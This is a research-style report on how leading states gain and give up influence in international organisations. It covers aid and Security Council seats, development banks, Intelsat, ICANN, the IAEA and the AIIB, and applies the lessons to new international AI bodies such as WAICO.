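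US aid to a country between 1946 and 2001 was on average 59% higher while the country held an elected seat on the UN Security Council, or about $16 million a year for a typical member. Aid from UN agencies was 8% higher, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. In years when the *New York Times* mentioned the Council often, the increases were nearly 170% for US aid and 53% for UN aid. US aid did not rise in the year before a country's election, and it returned to about its earlier level after the term ended. Governments begin campaigning for a seat years ahead and cannot know whether a crisis will occur during their term, so this pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the seat.

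The 170% figure depends partly on countries that went from no US aid to some. When Kuziemko and Werker left out the years without aid, the estimate for important years dropped to about 40%, which is still statistically significant.

Of the five UN agencies Kuziemko and Werker examined, only the children's fund, UNICEF, gave significantly more to Council members in important years, by 63%. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American, and they suggest that Washington used the agency as a tool of foreign policy. This part of the study is weaker, because the estimates for the other agencies are imprecise and UNICEF may not differ from them. Kuziemko and Werker also acknowledge that some of the extra money may have been earmarked US contributions, in which case Washington was directing its own money through UNICEF.

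Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland applied the same idea to the World Bank and the IMF. In data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, temporary members of the UN Security Council received more new World Bank projects, though not larger loans. In data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, temporary members were more likely to have an IMF programme. A further study of 314 IMF arrangements between 1992 and 2008 found that Council members' loans had about 30% fewer conditions.

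As with the concessions at Caracas, none of this proves that the money changed any votes. Later researchers checked whether the money went to countries that voted as the US wanted. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a CESifo working paper that uses Council voting records from 1960 to 2015, finds that US allies received more bilateral aid when they voted with Washington, while less friendly countries were rewarded through the IMF. The proposed explanation is that a president would rather not be seen paying a government that US voters dislike.

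US influence also seems to depend on who controls Congress. In an analysis covering 1961 to 2015, Council members that never voted against the United States received 62% more US aid than usual when the president's party held both chambers, but only 3% more when it did not. World Bank lending showed the opposite pattern, rising 6% when the president's party held both chambers and 67% when it did not. *Do domestic politics shape US influence in the World Bank?* likewise attributes most earlier findings of US influence at the Bank to years of divided government. An organisation's independence can therefore change with an election in its leading member, even if its rules stay the same.

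### The Inter-American Development Bank

The same methods give a different result at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to Latin America and the Caribbean. Its headquarters are in Washington, a few blocks from the World Bank's. The United States holds 30% of the IDB's votes, about twice its share at the World Bank, and can veto loans from the IDB's small fund for the poorest countries. If hosting a bank, funding it and holding a large share of its votes were enough to control it, US influence should be easy to detect at the IDB.

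*Informal influence in the Inter-American Development Bank* (Bland and Kilby, 2012) examined how fast the bank paid out its loans to 26 countries between 1984 and 2008. The board approves each loan, but the staff then control the payments, so a government that wants to speed them up or slow them down has to do it informally. *An Empirical Assessment of Informal Influence in the World Bank* (Kilby, 2013) also examined payment speed, and found that World Bank money arrived faster in countries that had made concessions to Washington on important UN votes. At the Inter-American Development Bank, that link disappeared once Bland and Kilby controlled for the loans each country already had.

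Two other things did affect how quickly the IDB paid out loans. While a country had a seat or an alternate's seat on the bank's board, it received about 21% more each year from a given stock of loans. Between 1984 and 1995, countries with significant US military aid received about 56% more, but this effect almost disappeared after 1995.

Bland and Kilby suggest that the United States has so much formal power at the IDB that it rarely needs informal power, which would fit Stone's theory. If so, its influence should appear earlier, when the board approves loans. Hernandez (2013), in *Does Inclusion Guarantee Institutional Autonomy?*, studied that stage from 1970 to 2007 and found little sign of US influence there either. US exports to a country, its UN votes and a Security Council seat did not reliably predict larger loans. Countries that received more US aid did get somewhat more from the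 bank, but the evidence for this was statistically weak.

Hernandez credits the borrowing countries, which hold just over half the votes, so the United States cannot block an ordinary loan without the support of at least one of them. This seems the better explanation, though the two studies do not fully agree. Bland and Kilby found that countries closer to Washington received more in total payments when earlier loans were not taken into account. They measured concessions on the votes that mattered to the State Department, while Hernandez used all General Assembly votes, which may be too broad a measure to detect a favour.

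Hernandez also found exceptions in sectors with quick and visible benefits, such as energy and finance, where loans went disproportionately to Security Council members and countries that received US aid. In 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to the bank's president about a proposed loan to Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the loan reportedly never came to a vote. A few such cases would hardly affect an average over decades. The method also compares each government with itself over time, so it would miss a country that Washington had always favoured.

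Borrowers held a majority of the votes, but in the 1980s the Reagan administration demanded that loans require 65%, and threatened to send its money to the World Bank instead. The borrowers refused. Under a later compromise, individual directors gained the power to delay loans, and the bank agreed to lend more in support of policy reforms in return for new capital. Babb (2009), in *Behind the Development Banks*, argues that the US has influence in such banks mainly because its support for them is half-hearted, which makes its threats to withhold money credible.

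One of the borrowers' protections at the Inter-American Development Bank was only a custom, that the president always came from Latin America. The members broke it in 2020 by electing Mauricio Claver-Carone, an official in the Trump administration. They removed him two years later after an ethics investigation and replaced him with a Brazilian.

### Senior posts and their effects

A country's share of staff posts is easier to measure than its pressure on a loan officer. Novosad and Werker (2014), in *Who Runs the International System?*, traced the nationalities of the most senior officials in the UN Secretariat over sixty years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries had the most posts relative to their size. Countries that were democratic, invested in diplomacy or had economic and military power were also better represented. US influence declined over the period, but the Secretariat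 remained more pro-American than the world at large.

A count of posts is a poor measure of a country's control over the UN, because it can rank the Nordic countries highly, and few people would say that they dominate the organisation. Which posts a country holds matters more. The General Assembly has said that, as a general rule, no official in a senior post should be succeeded by a compatriot, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*. In practice, four permanent members of the Security Council have held particular portfolios: France peacekeeping, the United States political affairs, Russia counter-terrorism and Britain humanitarian affairs, as Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes.

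A country that gains a top post at a UN agency also gains lower ones. In data on 25 agencies from 1996 to 2022, a country's professional staff at an agency grew about four percentage points a year faster after one of its nationals became head or deputy head. A country with 100 professionals would gain about 20 more over five years. The growth did not begin before the appointment, and the number of support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, did not change. The effect weakened for rich countries after 2010 and became clearer for developing ones. China has held more of the top posts since 2005, so both China and the United States can gain influence this way.

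These figures show that governments value posts and can use one to obtain others, but not that the additional staff make different decisions. Testing that would require data on how officials of different nationalities handle similar cases.

### The evidence for each lever

| Lever | Best statistical evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Comparisons of a few development banks | Almost missing |
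| Funding | Better loan terms for countries useful to the main funder | Strong for large shareholders at the IMF and World Bank; weak for earmarking |
| Chairing | Faster payments to countries on the IDB's board | Missing for chairs; moderate for board seats |
| Staffing | More staff from the countries of agency heads | Strong for posts; weak for decisions |

The grade for hosting is low because organisations almost never move, so researchers cannot compare the same body before and after a move and must compare similar banks instead. The World Bank and the IDB are both based in Washington, but researchers find consistent informal US influence only at the World Bank. The Asian Development Bank is based in Manila, yet Kilby's work on its payments finds influence from Japan and the United States. A seat in a powerful state's capital therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for influence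 over lending. The evidence is weak, because the banks also differ in their voting rules and in who picks the president. Loan data would also miss a host's power to refuse visas.

There is more evidence for funding than for any other source of influence, but the studies of the IMF and World Bank cannot separate its effect from the others. The United States is the largest shareholder of both, hosts both, and by custom names the World Bank's president, so the results measure the combined effect of these advantages. A state that had only some of them in an AI body might have less influence, as apparently happened at the IDB.

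Earmarked contributions have received less testing of this kind. In the data on 25 UN agencies, countries gave more voluntary money while one of their nationals led the agency, and larger contributions were associated with more staff from the contributing country. The effect of leadership on staffing looked stronger in agencies that relied more on voluntary money, but the difference could be due to chance. Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg found that earmarking made World Bank projects more expensive to supervise and less successful. Their study concerns performance and leaves open whether a donor's earmarked money also draws staff away from work that other members want.

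The IDB result is at best suggestive about the influence of chairs. A country with a board seat can press its own case when its loans are moving slowly, but a chair's main power is over the agenda, which payment data do not measure. A chair that rotates on a fixed schedule would allow a better test, as the Security Council's fixed terms do.

### From loans to safety standards

Even the Security Council studies are not true experiments. UN members choose who joins the Council, and regional powers such as Brazil serve more often than small states. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that countries that give more foreign aid are more likely to win election. This is a minor problem for Kuziemko and Werker, who studied countries that mostly receive aid, and the end of a term is fixed in any case. The studies of UN voting, staffing and the IDB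 have no comparable source of chance, and instead control for the other causes that researchers thought of and could measure.

The choice of organisations is a bigger limitation. Researchers study lenders because loans leave good records, and most focus on the United States because it has the largest share of votes. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China leads, made its first loans only in 2016. Journals also tend to prefer positive results, so published studies may exaggerate how common such influence is.

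Loans are convenient favours because each goes to one country, its size is adjustable, and other members barely notice the cost. Safety standards should be harder to trade for votes because they apply to every developer at once, so a government that weakened one for a friend would weaken it for its rivals too. But an AI body would also decide many individual cases, such as which model to test first, how long a company may take to fix a fault and who may use scarce computing power. These resemble the decisions that World Bank staff make after a loan is approved, where Kilby found US influence.

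Assessments may also be open to influence. *Do domestic politics shape US influence in the World Bank?* reports a political bias in the project ratings of the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which judges whether projects worked. Of these studies' results, this is the closest parallel to testing AI models, and it suggests that a separate evaluation office is not enough to prevent political bias in ratings.

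The lending studies also concern favours to third countries. The United States does not borrow from the World Bank, so the studies cannot show how the Bank would treat a loan to its largest shareholder. An AI body would have to test models from companies in its leading member state. That government would have more at stake in those tests than it does in a loan to a friendly country, and the companies would have their own reasons to press for a good result.

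## Case histories of four other organisations: Intelsat, ICANN, the IAEA and the AIIB

The lending studies measure a powerful state's influence while it lasts, but they offer little evidence on how such a state loses its advantages or why it might give them up. The histories of four organisations offer some. Intelsat ran a new commercial technology in which one country had a long lead. ICANN co-ordinates the internet's system of names. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects a dangerous technology, and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) has China as its leading member. These four were chosen because each resembles a possible AI body in some way. They are not a random sample, so they can suggest how control changes hands but not how often.

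### Intelsat: a majority that lasted nine years

Intelsat began in August 1964 as a joint venture to build and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. It was based in Washington, and its US member was Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 act of Congress. The founding terms, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a quota that set its share of both costs and votes. Comsat's quota was 61%. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the Vatican 0.05%.

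Comsat could therefore win any ordinary vote alone, and nothing could pass without it. On fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, a proposal needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 points. The European members had 30.5% between them, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Comsat needed at least one European partner. But if the committee had not agreed within sixty days, the extra requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply, so the Europeans could only delay those decisions.

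New members would reduce everyone's quota, but the agreement limited the newcomers to 17% in total. Comsat's share could therefore never fall below 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%. As Intelsat's manager, Comsat also drew up the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and placed the contracts. Intelsat bought from the best bidders, which were mostly American. By 1972 about 52% of its capital came from the United States, and it spent 92% of its money there.

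The Europeans had won one concession in 1964 by negotiating together. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reports that Comsat wanted to deal with governments one at a time, and the Europeans refused. They could not build a rival system, so they accepted temporary US control in return for a promise to renegotiate. The agreement required a report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969 and a conference within three months of it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that US negotiators expected to make promises about the later terms in exchange for early control, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

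The conference opened on schedule in Washington in February 1969. In a US position paper from the previous November, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, Doyle and Miller (1968) judged that a permanent US veto was "not obtainable" because the Europeans would object too strongly. They advised trading it for something, such as a guarantee that Comsat would stay on as manager. They also saw a way to give up the veto and lose little. If the new rules said only that no two members could block a decision, Washington could almost certainly find two or more others unwilling to overrule it. They wanted to give the proposed assembly of all members "anything we can to enhance its prestige" without moving the basic decisions there.

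The talks took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the US delegation for most of that time and chaired the conference, described them in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), conducted for a Comsat history project. The breakthrough came in 1970, when Japan and Australia put together a compromise. The resulting *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, published by the United Nations in 1981, came into force in February 1973. It created an assembly in which each country had one vote, but left most business to a board that weighted votes by each member's use of the system. No member could cast more than 40% of the board's votes. Comsat kept the technical management under a contract that ran for six more years.

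A substantive decision on the new board needed the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors. Comsat held 40% of the votes, so the other governors could not reach two-thirds without it. They could still pass a decision the second way unless Comsat had three allies on the board of about twenty. These rules met the European governments' demand of October 1968 that no combination of one, two or three large members should be able to impose or prevent a decision. The rules also suited Washington's fallback plan fairly well, because it was not hard for Comsat to find three allies.

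The other members could not have forced this change. The interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement took effect, and the replacement needed the approval of members holding two-thirds of the quotas. The others together held less than that, so a deadlock would have left Comsat in charge. Washburn thought Comsat's managers accepted the change because they could see how the organisation was developing. Membership grew from 69 to 79 during the talks, and the US share was bound to fall as other countries used the system more. Washburn was defending his own bargain, and he recalled that Comsat's chairman, James McCormick, took it almost as a personal defeat. But his account fits the 1968 paper, which had given up on the veto before the conference began. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations, and it wanted a system that looked international because the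 Soviet Union was planning its own.

Washington also kept a source of power that the agreement did not mention, because it had the only rockets in the West able to put a large communications satellite into the right orbit. The Europeans wanted their own regional satellites, and under the new agreement Intelsat's assembly could only advise on whether these would harm the global system. In January 1971 Johnson, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, told Comsat's president that the United States would promise launches only for satellites that two-thirds of the assembly approved. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if Washington was opposed. For a government without rockets, the assembly's advice would have been close to binding. European governments approved their own launcher, Ariane, in 1973, partly because they feared that the United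 States would refuse to launch their satellites.

The weakness of that rule later helped the United States. In 1985 US regulators were approving private competitors to Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that Washington could go ahead even if the assembly objected. Comsat's share fell as its use of the system fell. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, put it at 19% in the mid-1990s, still the largest of any member. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then its satellites had to compete with fibre-optic cables, and Washington no longer had a Cold War reason to support it.

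### ICANN: a promise that took eighteen years

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) co-ordinates the internet's root zone, the master list computers use to find addresses ending in .com, .br or .org. It is a non-profit company under Californian law, founded in 1998 and based in Los Angeles. Companies that sell domain names fund it through fees, so the US government has never been able to withhold its budget. Its board consists mostly of engineers, business people and lawyers from many countries, while other governments sit on a committee that can only advise.

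The US government had funded the early internet, and its position rested on a contract under which ICANN managed the root zone for the Department of Commerce at no charge. The department had to authorise each change to the zone before the US company VeriSign carried it out. In theory, Washington could have refused to let a country change the operator of its domain, or removed the domain altogether. It is not known to have done either for political reasons, but other governments disliked depending on its restraint.

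The clearest sign of US influence is the dispute over .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography. ICANN's board agreed to negotiate a contract for it in June 2005. That August, after US religious groups had organised thousands of letters against it, a senior US Commerce Department official asked ICANN to allow more time for objections. The board rejected the domain in 2006 and again in 2007. An outside review panel later found that ICANN had not followed its own rules, and the board approved the domain in 2011, although the US government still had doubts. Several other governments had also objected in 2005, which weakens the episode as evidence of US control.

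The US government had said in 1998 that it would end its role by September 2000. It let that date pass, and in 2005 it announced that it would keep its authority over the root zone. Brazil, China, Iran and others were then pressing to transfer that authority to an international body, and the European Union wanted a new arrangement among governments. A UN summit in Tunis that November gave them a forum for discussion, but the contract did not change.

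In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed how widely the agency was collecting internet communications. The disclosures made the US claim to be a neutral guardian of the internet hard to defend, although they did not involve the root zone. In October the heads of ICANN and nine other technical organisations, several of them based in the United States, met in Montevideo and called for a faster move to a global arrangement. Days later ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, met Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose communications the NSA had reportedly monitored, and they planned a conference in São Paulo.

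In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would let the contract lapse if ICANN and its users produced an acceptable plan. It ruled out any plan that replaced the department with governments or an intergovernmental organisation. The users took two years to write a plan, which gave a body representing companies, technical groups, internet users and governments the power to reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors. Republicans in Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, called the plan a gift to Russia and China, and Congress twice barred the department from spending money on the handover. Four US states sued to stop it, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

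Foreign protest alone had achieved little in 2005. In 2014, by contrast, ICANN itself and much of the US internet industry wanted the change, and the alternative to US oversight was no longer a UN agency. By giving up a power it barely used, the Obama administration made it harder for other governments to argue that they should have it.

ICANN is still based in the United States. In 2020 it was deciding whether to let a private equity firm buy the non-profit company that runs .org. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, wrote to oppose the sale, and two weeks later ICANN's board refused its consent. Many users had also opposed the sale, but no other government had comparable legal authority over ICANN. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the root zone. ICANN declined, saying that its role was to keep the internet working.

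### The IAEA: inspectors who contradicted their largest funder

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, and opened in 1957. US officials wrote the first drafts of its statute with a small group of Western governments, then admitted the Soviet Union, India and others to the talks. The agency is based in Vienna, the capital of a neutral country. The United States pays about a quarter of its regular budget and is also its largest voluntary donor. The first director general, the former US congressman Sterling Cole, served one four-year term. His five successors came from Sweden (twice), Egypt, Japan and Argentina.

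Thirty-five countries sit on the IAEA's board of governors. Each year the outgoing board designates about thirteen of them, chiefly those most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest. In practice this gives the United States a permanent seat, along with Russia, China, Britain, France and several others. Each governor has one vote, there is no veto, and the chair changes every year. A similar rule could easily be applied to an AI body, where it would seat the states most advanced in AI without naming them.

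The United States gained most from deciding who would face inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept any. The United States volunteered some of its civilian sites but kept the right to exclude anything connected with national security. The agency therefore spends its effort checking other countries.

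The United States has also used its funding to put pressure on the IAEA. In September 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the agency's general conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States walked out, suspended its participation and withheld funds until the agency confirmed early in 1983 that Israel was still a full member.

The hardest test of the inspectors' independence came in Iraq. The Bush administration argued in 2002 that Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear weapons programme. It cited Iraqi purchases of aluminium tubes, which it thought were for uranium centrifuges, and documents about a deal to buy uranium from Niger. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq that November under a Security Council resolution that the United States had proposed. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, told the Council that they had found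 no evidence of a revived programme. He said the tubes were probably for rockets and the Niger documents were not authentic. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. US forces invaded within two weeks, and their own search later also found no revived programme.

ElBaradei could say this because his staff had gathered their own evidence by visiting the sites, interviewing Iraqi engineers and comparing the names and dates in the Niger documents with public records. He also had the support of France, Germany and Russia, which opposed the war and welcomed the findings. The United States then tried to deny him a third term, but it found no rival candidate with enough support. It dropped its opposition in June 2005, when the board reappointed him by consensus. That autumn he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize.

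The agency could contradict the United States but not restrain it, much as the OAS could deplore the invasion of Panama without reversing it. But one dispute doesn't show how the agency usually behaves. In a 2009 cable, later leaked, the US mission in Vienna reported that ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, had said he was firmly on the US side on senior appointments and on Iran. Amano had needed several ballots to win the post, and may have been flattering a government whose support he wanted. Both men worked under the same rules, which suggests that how far the agency follows Washington depends a good deal on who is director general.

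### The AIIB: a blocking share and a home seat

China proposed the AIIB in 2013, partly because the United States and Europe were slow to give it more votes at the IMF and World Bank. Washington urged its allies to stay out, but Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and most of the large European economies followed. The bank opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members. The United States and Japan have never joined. China subscribed about $30 billion of the bank's $100 billion capital. Both presidents so far, Jin Liqun and, since January 2026, Zou Jiayi, are former Chinese vice-ministers of finance. The president chairs the board of directors, whose twelve members are part-time and live outside Beijing.

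China has about 26.5% of the votes in the AIIB, and India, the next largest member, has 7% to 8%. Most decisions need a simple majority, which China can neither reach nor prevent alone. The most important decisions need three-quarters of the votes. These include electing or removing the president, changing the size of the board, increasing the capital and amending the charter. The other members together have about 73.5%, so China can block any of these decisions.

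If the AIIB issued about 6% more votes and China took none of them, China's share would fall to 25% and its veto would be in doubt. Chinese officials said in 2015 that the veto was a natural result of the contributions and that new members might dilute it. But the bank has few unissued shares, and creating many more would require a capital increase, which China can veto. China's share therefore can't fall far without its agreement, whereas Comsat's share of Intelsat fell automatically as other countries made more telephone calls.

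The AIIB's other members won their main changes before the bank opened. China at first expected to provide up to half of the capital, which would have given it a far larger share of the votes than it ended up with. Its share fell as more countries applied. European governments were able to press for lending standards close to the World Bank's because China wanted them to join. Their membership helped the bank get a top credit rating and answered the US charge that it would be a tool of Chinese policy.

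Bob Pickard, the bank's Canadian head of communications, revived that charge in June 2023. He resigned, left China at once, and said publicly that Communist Party members dominated the bank and that Canada gained nothing from belonging to it. Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, froze her government's dealings with the bank the same day and ordered a review. The bank called the allegations baseless, and three weeks later its internal inquiry reported finding no evidence of improper influence on decisions. In December Freeland extended the freeze and said Canada would consult its partners.

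Neither account is strong evidence. Pickard worked inside the bank for about fifteen months, but he described who had access to the president's office and did not identify a loan that the party had changed. The bank's account came from its investigation of itself. No other member suspended its participation, though several, including India and Britain, had reasons to be suspicious of Beijing.

The AIIB's lending record does not suggest that China simply rewards its friends. India has been the largest borrower, although it is China's rival and has refused to join the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In June 2020 the bank approved a $750 million loan to India two days after Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another on their disputed border. In March 2022 it put its business with Belarus and Russia, its third-largest shareholder, on hold because of the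 war in Ukraine, while China was criticising Western sanctions. But the bank had its own financial reasons for caution, because it borrows dollars from investors.

China may still benefit from the bank in subtler ways. In a 2021 article, the political scientists Ayse Kaya, Christopher Kilby and Jonathan Kay distinguished two ways China might use it, either to supplement the influence it already has through its own loans or to reach governments where that influence is weak. Lending to India fits the second better. The bank also affects its competitors. Jing Qian, James Vreeland and Jianzhi Zhao found that developing countries that helped to set up the AIIB took on about a fifth fewer new World Bank infrastructure projects afterwards. Those borrowers gained an alternative to a US-led lender, which benefits China even if it never interferes in a loan. The bank approved only about three hundred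 projects in its first ten years, too few for the kind of test that researchers have run on the World Bank.

### What made a leading state let go

| Organisation | Leading state's early advantage | What it gave up | Years taken | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | 61% of the votes, and the manager's role | Its majority, then the management | 9 and 15 | The largest share, the seat and, for some years, the rockets |
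| ICANN | Approval of every change to the root zone | The contract | 18 | Legal authority as host |
| IAEA | The first director general | The top post | 4 | A lasting board seat, a quarter of the budget, exemption from compulsory inspection |
| AIIB | A veto on major decisions, the seat and the presidency | Nothing since the bank opened | More than 10 so far | All of them |

The United States gave up formal control at Intelsat and ICANN when that control was already losing its value. Comsat's share was going to shrink anyway, and the Commerce Department's approval of root-zone changes had become a formality that caused more trouble than it was worth. The IAEA is a weaker example, since Washington never had a majority there and the Soviet Union was a member from the start. No case shows a leading state surrendering something it still considered vital. The United States did not give Intelsat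 control of its rockets or let the IAEA inspect its weapons sites.

A written deadline helped when other governments were parties to it. An international agreement set Intelsat's deadline, and the conference met on time, though the new terms took effect three years later than planned. ICANN's deadline was in a policy paper that the US government could revise alone, and the government missed it by sixteen years. Intelsat's deadline guaranteed only a negotiation. The founders could have given it more force by ending the interim terms on a fixed date, so that Comsat would also have lost its position if the talks had deadlocked.

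In each case the other members also had something the leading state wanted. Foreign telephone companies could build ground stations, the internet's engineers could give or withhold their support, and European governments could make a Chinese bank respectable. They had most influence before they provided these things, which is why the AIIB's members won most of their concessions before 2016. Countries with data centres, chip-making equipment or large markets would have similar influence over an AI body, and would likewise have reason to use it before they join.

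Outright protest had a poorer record. It has changed nothing visible at the AIIB, and it failed against the US government's contract with ICANN in 2005. It worked at ICANN after 2013, when American companies and technical experts joined in and there was a successor that Washington could accept. That successor was a private body under Californian law, so the Brazilian or Chinese government could fairly ask how much control had left the United States.

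## Who hosts, funds and chairs today's international AI bodies

The AIIB's members won most of their concessions before the bank opened, and members of WAICO, the newest AI organisation, are at that stage now. Thirty-eight states have signed the treaty that founds WAICO in Shanghai, but none had ratified it until China did in November 2026. The other international AI bodies are looser. The US-led Pax Silica has no treaty, the network of government testing institutes has no budget of its own, and the UN's scientific panel can only write reports.

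| Body | Seat | Money | Chair or lead | Staff | How it decides | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Shanghai | Members' dues on a graded scale, and approved gifts | A chair whom the council elects | A secretariat, still being set up | Consensus, then two-thirds | Training, matching suppliers with users, aligning standards |
| Pax Silica | None; summits in Washington | No common budget | US State Department | US officials | Governments sign declarations | Political promises on supply chains and AI policy |
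| Network of testing institutes | None | Each institute pays for its own work | US at first, Britain since December 2025 | The institutes' own scientists | Agreement among the institutes | Joint tests and shared methods |
| UN scientific panel | UN | UN resources and gifts | Two co-chairs, one from a developing country | 40 experts, with UN support | The experts agree a text | Reports that bind nobody |
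| UN Global Dialogue | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 | UN resources and gifts | Two co-chairs from member states | UN officials | No votes; the co-chairs write a summary | Discussion |
| OECD partnership | Paris | OECD dues and gifts | Member governments | OECD officials | Consensus | Research, principles, voluntary reporting by companies |
| AI summits | A new host each time | The host | The host | The host's officials | Voluntary declarations | Political promises |

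None of these bodies can make a company hand over a model for testing or open a data centre to inspectors. A leading state therefore has less to gain from controlling them than from controlling a body like the IAEA, so their record so far is weak evidence of how such a state would treat a more powerful body.

### WAICO's rules

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI co-operation organisation at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, and one more had joined by November. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*,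 2026).

Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, analysed the agreement clause by clause and calls WAICO a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. But the rules give China no special position apart from hosting the headquarters. Every member sits on the council, which makes decisions and elects its own chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Pan American Union's members won the right to elect a chairman only in 1923, but they kept choosing the US Secretary of State.

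The council needs two-thirds of its 38 members, or 26, for a quorum, and it tries to decide by consensus. If it can't reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If only 26 members attend and vote, 18 of them can pass a decision. If all 38 vote, a decision needs 26 votes, so China would need 12 partners to block it, whereas at the AIIB it can veto the most important decisions alone. Someone must judge when every effort at consensus has failed, and in most organisations that is the chair. The agreement leaves the chair's powers to rules of procedure that the council has yet to write.

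Those rules could come from a very small group, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras notes that two members would make a quorum in a council of three. Both would have to agree, since a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, so Magliveras is mistaken in warning that one vote could be enough. China could therefore never act alone, and two other members could outvote it. But the first states to ratify, including China, can write the rules of procedure, adopt the financial regulations and rule on applications from countries that did not sign. A signatory that waits may find all this settled. The low threshold also gives future members less influence than they had over the AIIB. China needs only two of its 37 co-signatories to begin, so the rest would have to hold back together to win a concession.

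China wants more than two other countries to join WAICO. 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quote a foreign ministry spokesman who described China as the organisation's initiator and host and said it hoped more countries would join. WAICO would have little standing with only three members, so a group of middle-sized signatories that offered to ratify together could ask for something in return.

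Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, in which the top class pays 50 units and the least developed countries pay half a unit. The scale may also take account of each country's level of development. If China paid 50 units and the other 37 members paid an average of 2, China's share would be 50 out of 124, or about 40%. If it then stopped paying, the others would have to raise their dues by about two-thirds to make up the loss. These figures are illustrative, because the council has not yet set the scale.

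WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. It can also earn revenue from joint projects. Chinese AI companies are obvious potential donors, and a gift can shape an organisation even without conditions, as Andrew Carnegie's did when he paid for most of the Pan American Union's headquarters.

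Little is public about WAICO's staff. Magliveras describes no rule for choosing the head of its secretariat. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reported in August 2026 that WAICO was still settling its leadership (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). The choice of secretariat head may matter more than the choice of chair. Only US citizens directed the Pan-American office in Washington during its first 56 years.

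A member can leave with one year's notice, half what the OAS requires. The agreement's purposes are broad but limited to civilian uses. They include training, open-source software, "matching" countries that need AI with those that supply it, and aligning governance rules and technical standards. The listed functions do not include testing or inspecting frontier models.

### The Latin American and Caribbean members

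Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela signed the agreement on the first day. Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Cuba and Nicaragua are outside the OAS, and Venezuela signed six months after US forces seized its president. WAICO gives these three governments a forum without the United States, as Bolívar's league would have done. However, another great power, China, hosts it.

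Brazil's reasons are probably more commercial. A report carried by Forum Macao, which links China with Portuguese-speaking countries, mentioned Brazil's signature alongside its growing contacts with China over cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. Brazil also belongs to the OECD's AI partnership, so it has other forums to work through.

Five other Latin American states have joined the US-led Pax Silica: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. None of them had signed the WAICO agreement by August. Only Kazakhstan appears in both groups' July membership lists in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026). Indonesia's co-ordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, told reporters that the two groups were "not necessarily at odds". If more governments agreed, the US and China would each have to compete for members that could turn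 to the other.

### The case for WAICO, and the fears about it

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. He said AI development should be a symphony, not a solo performance by one country. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative. He argued that every nation needs "a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI.

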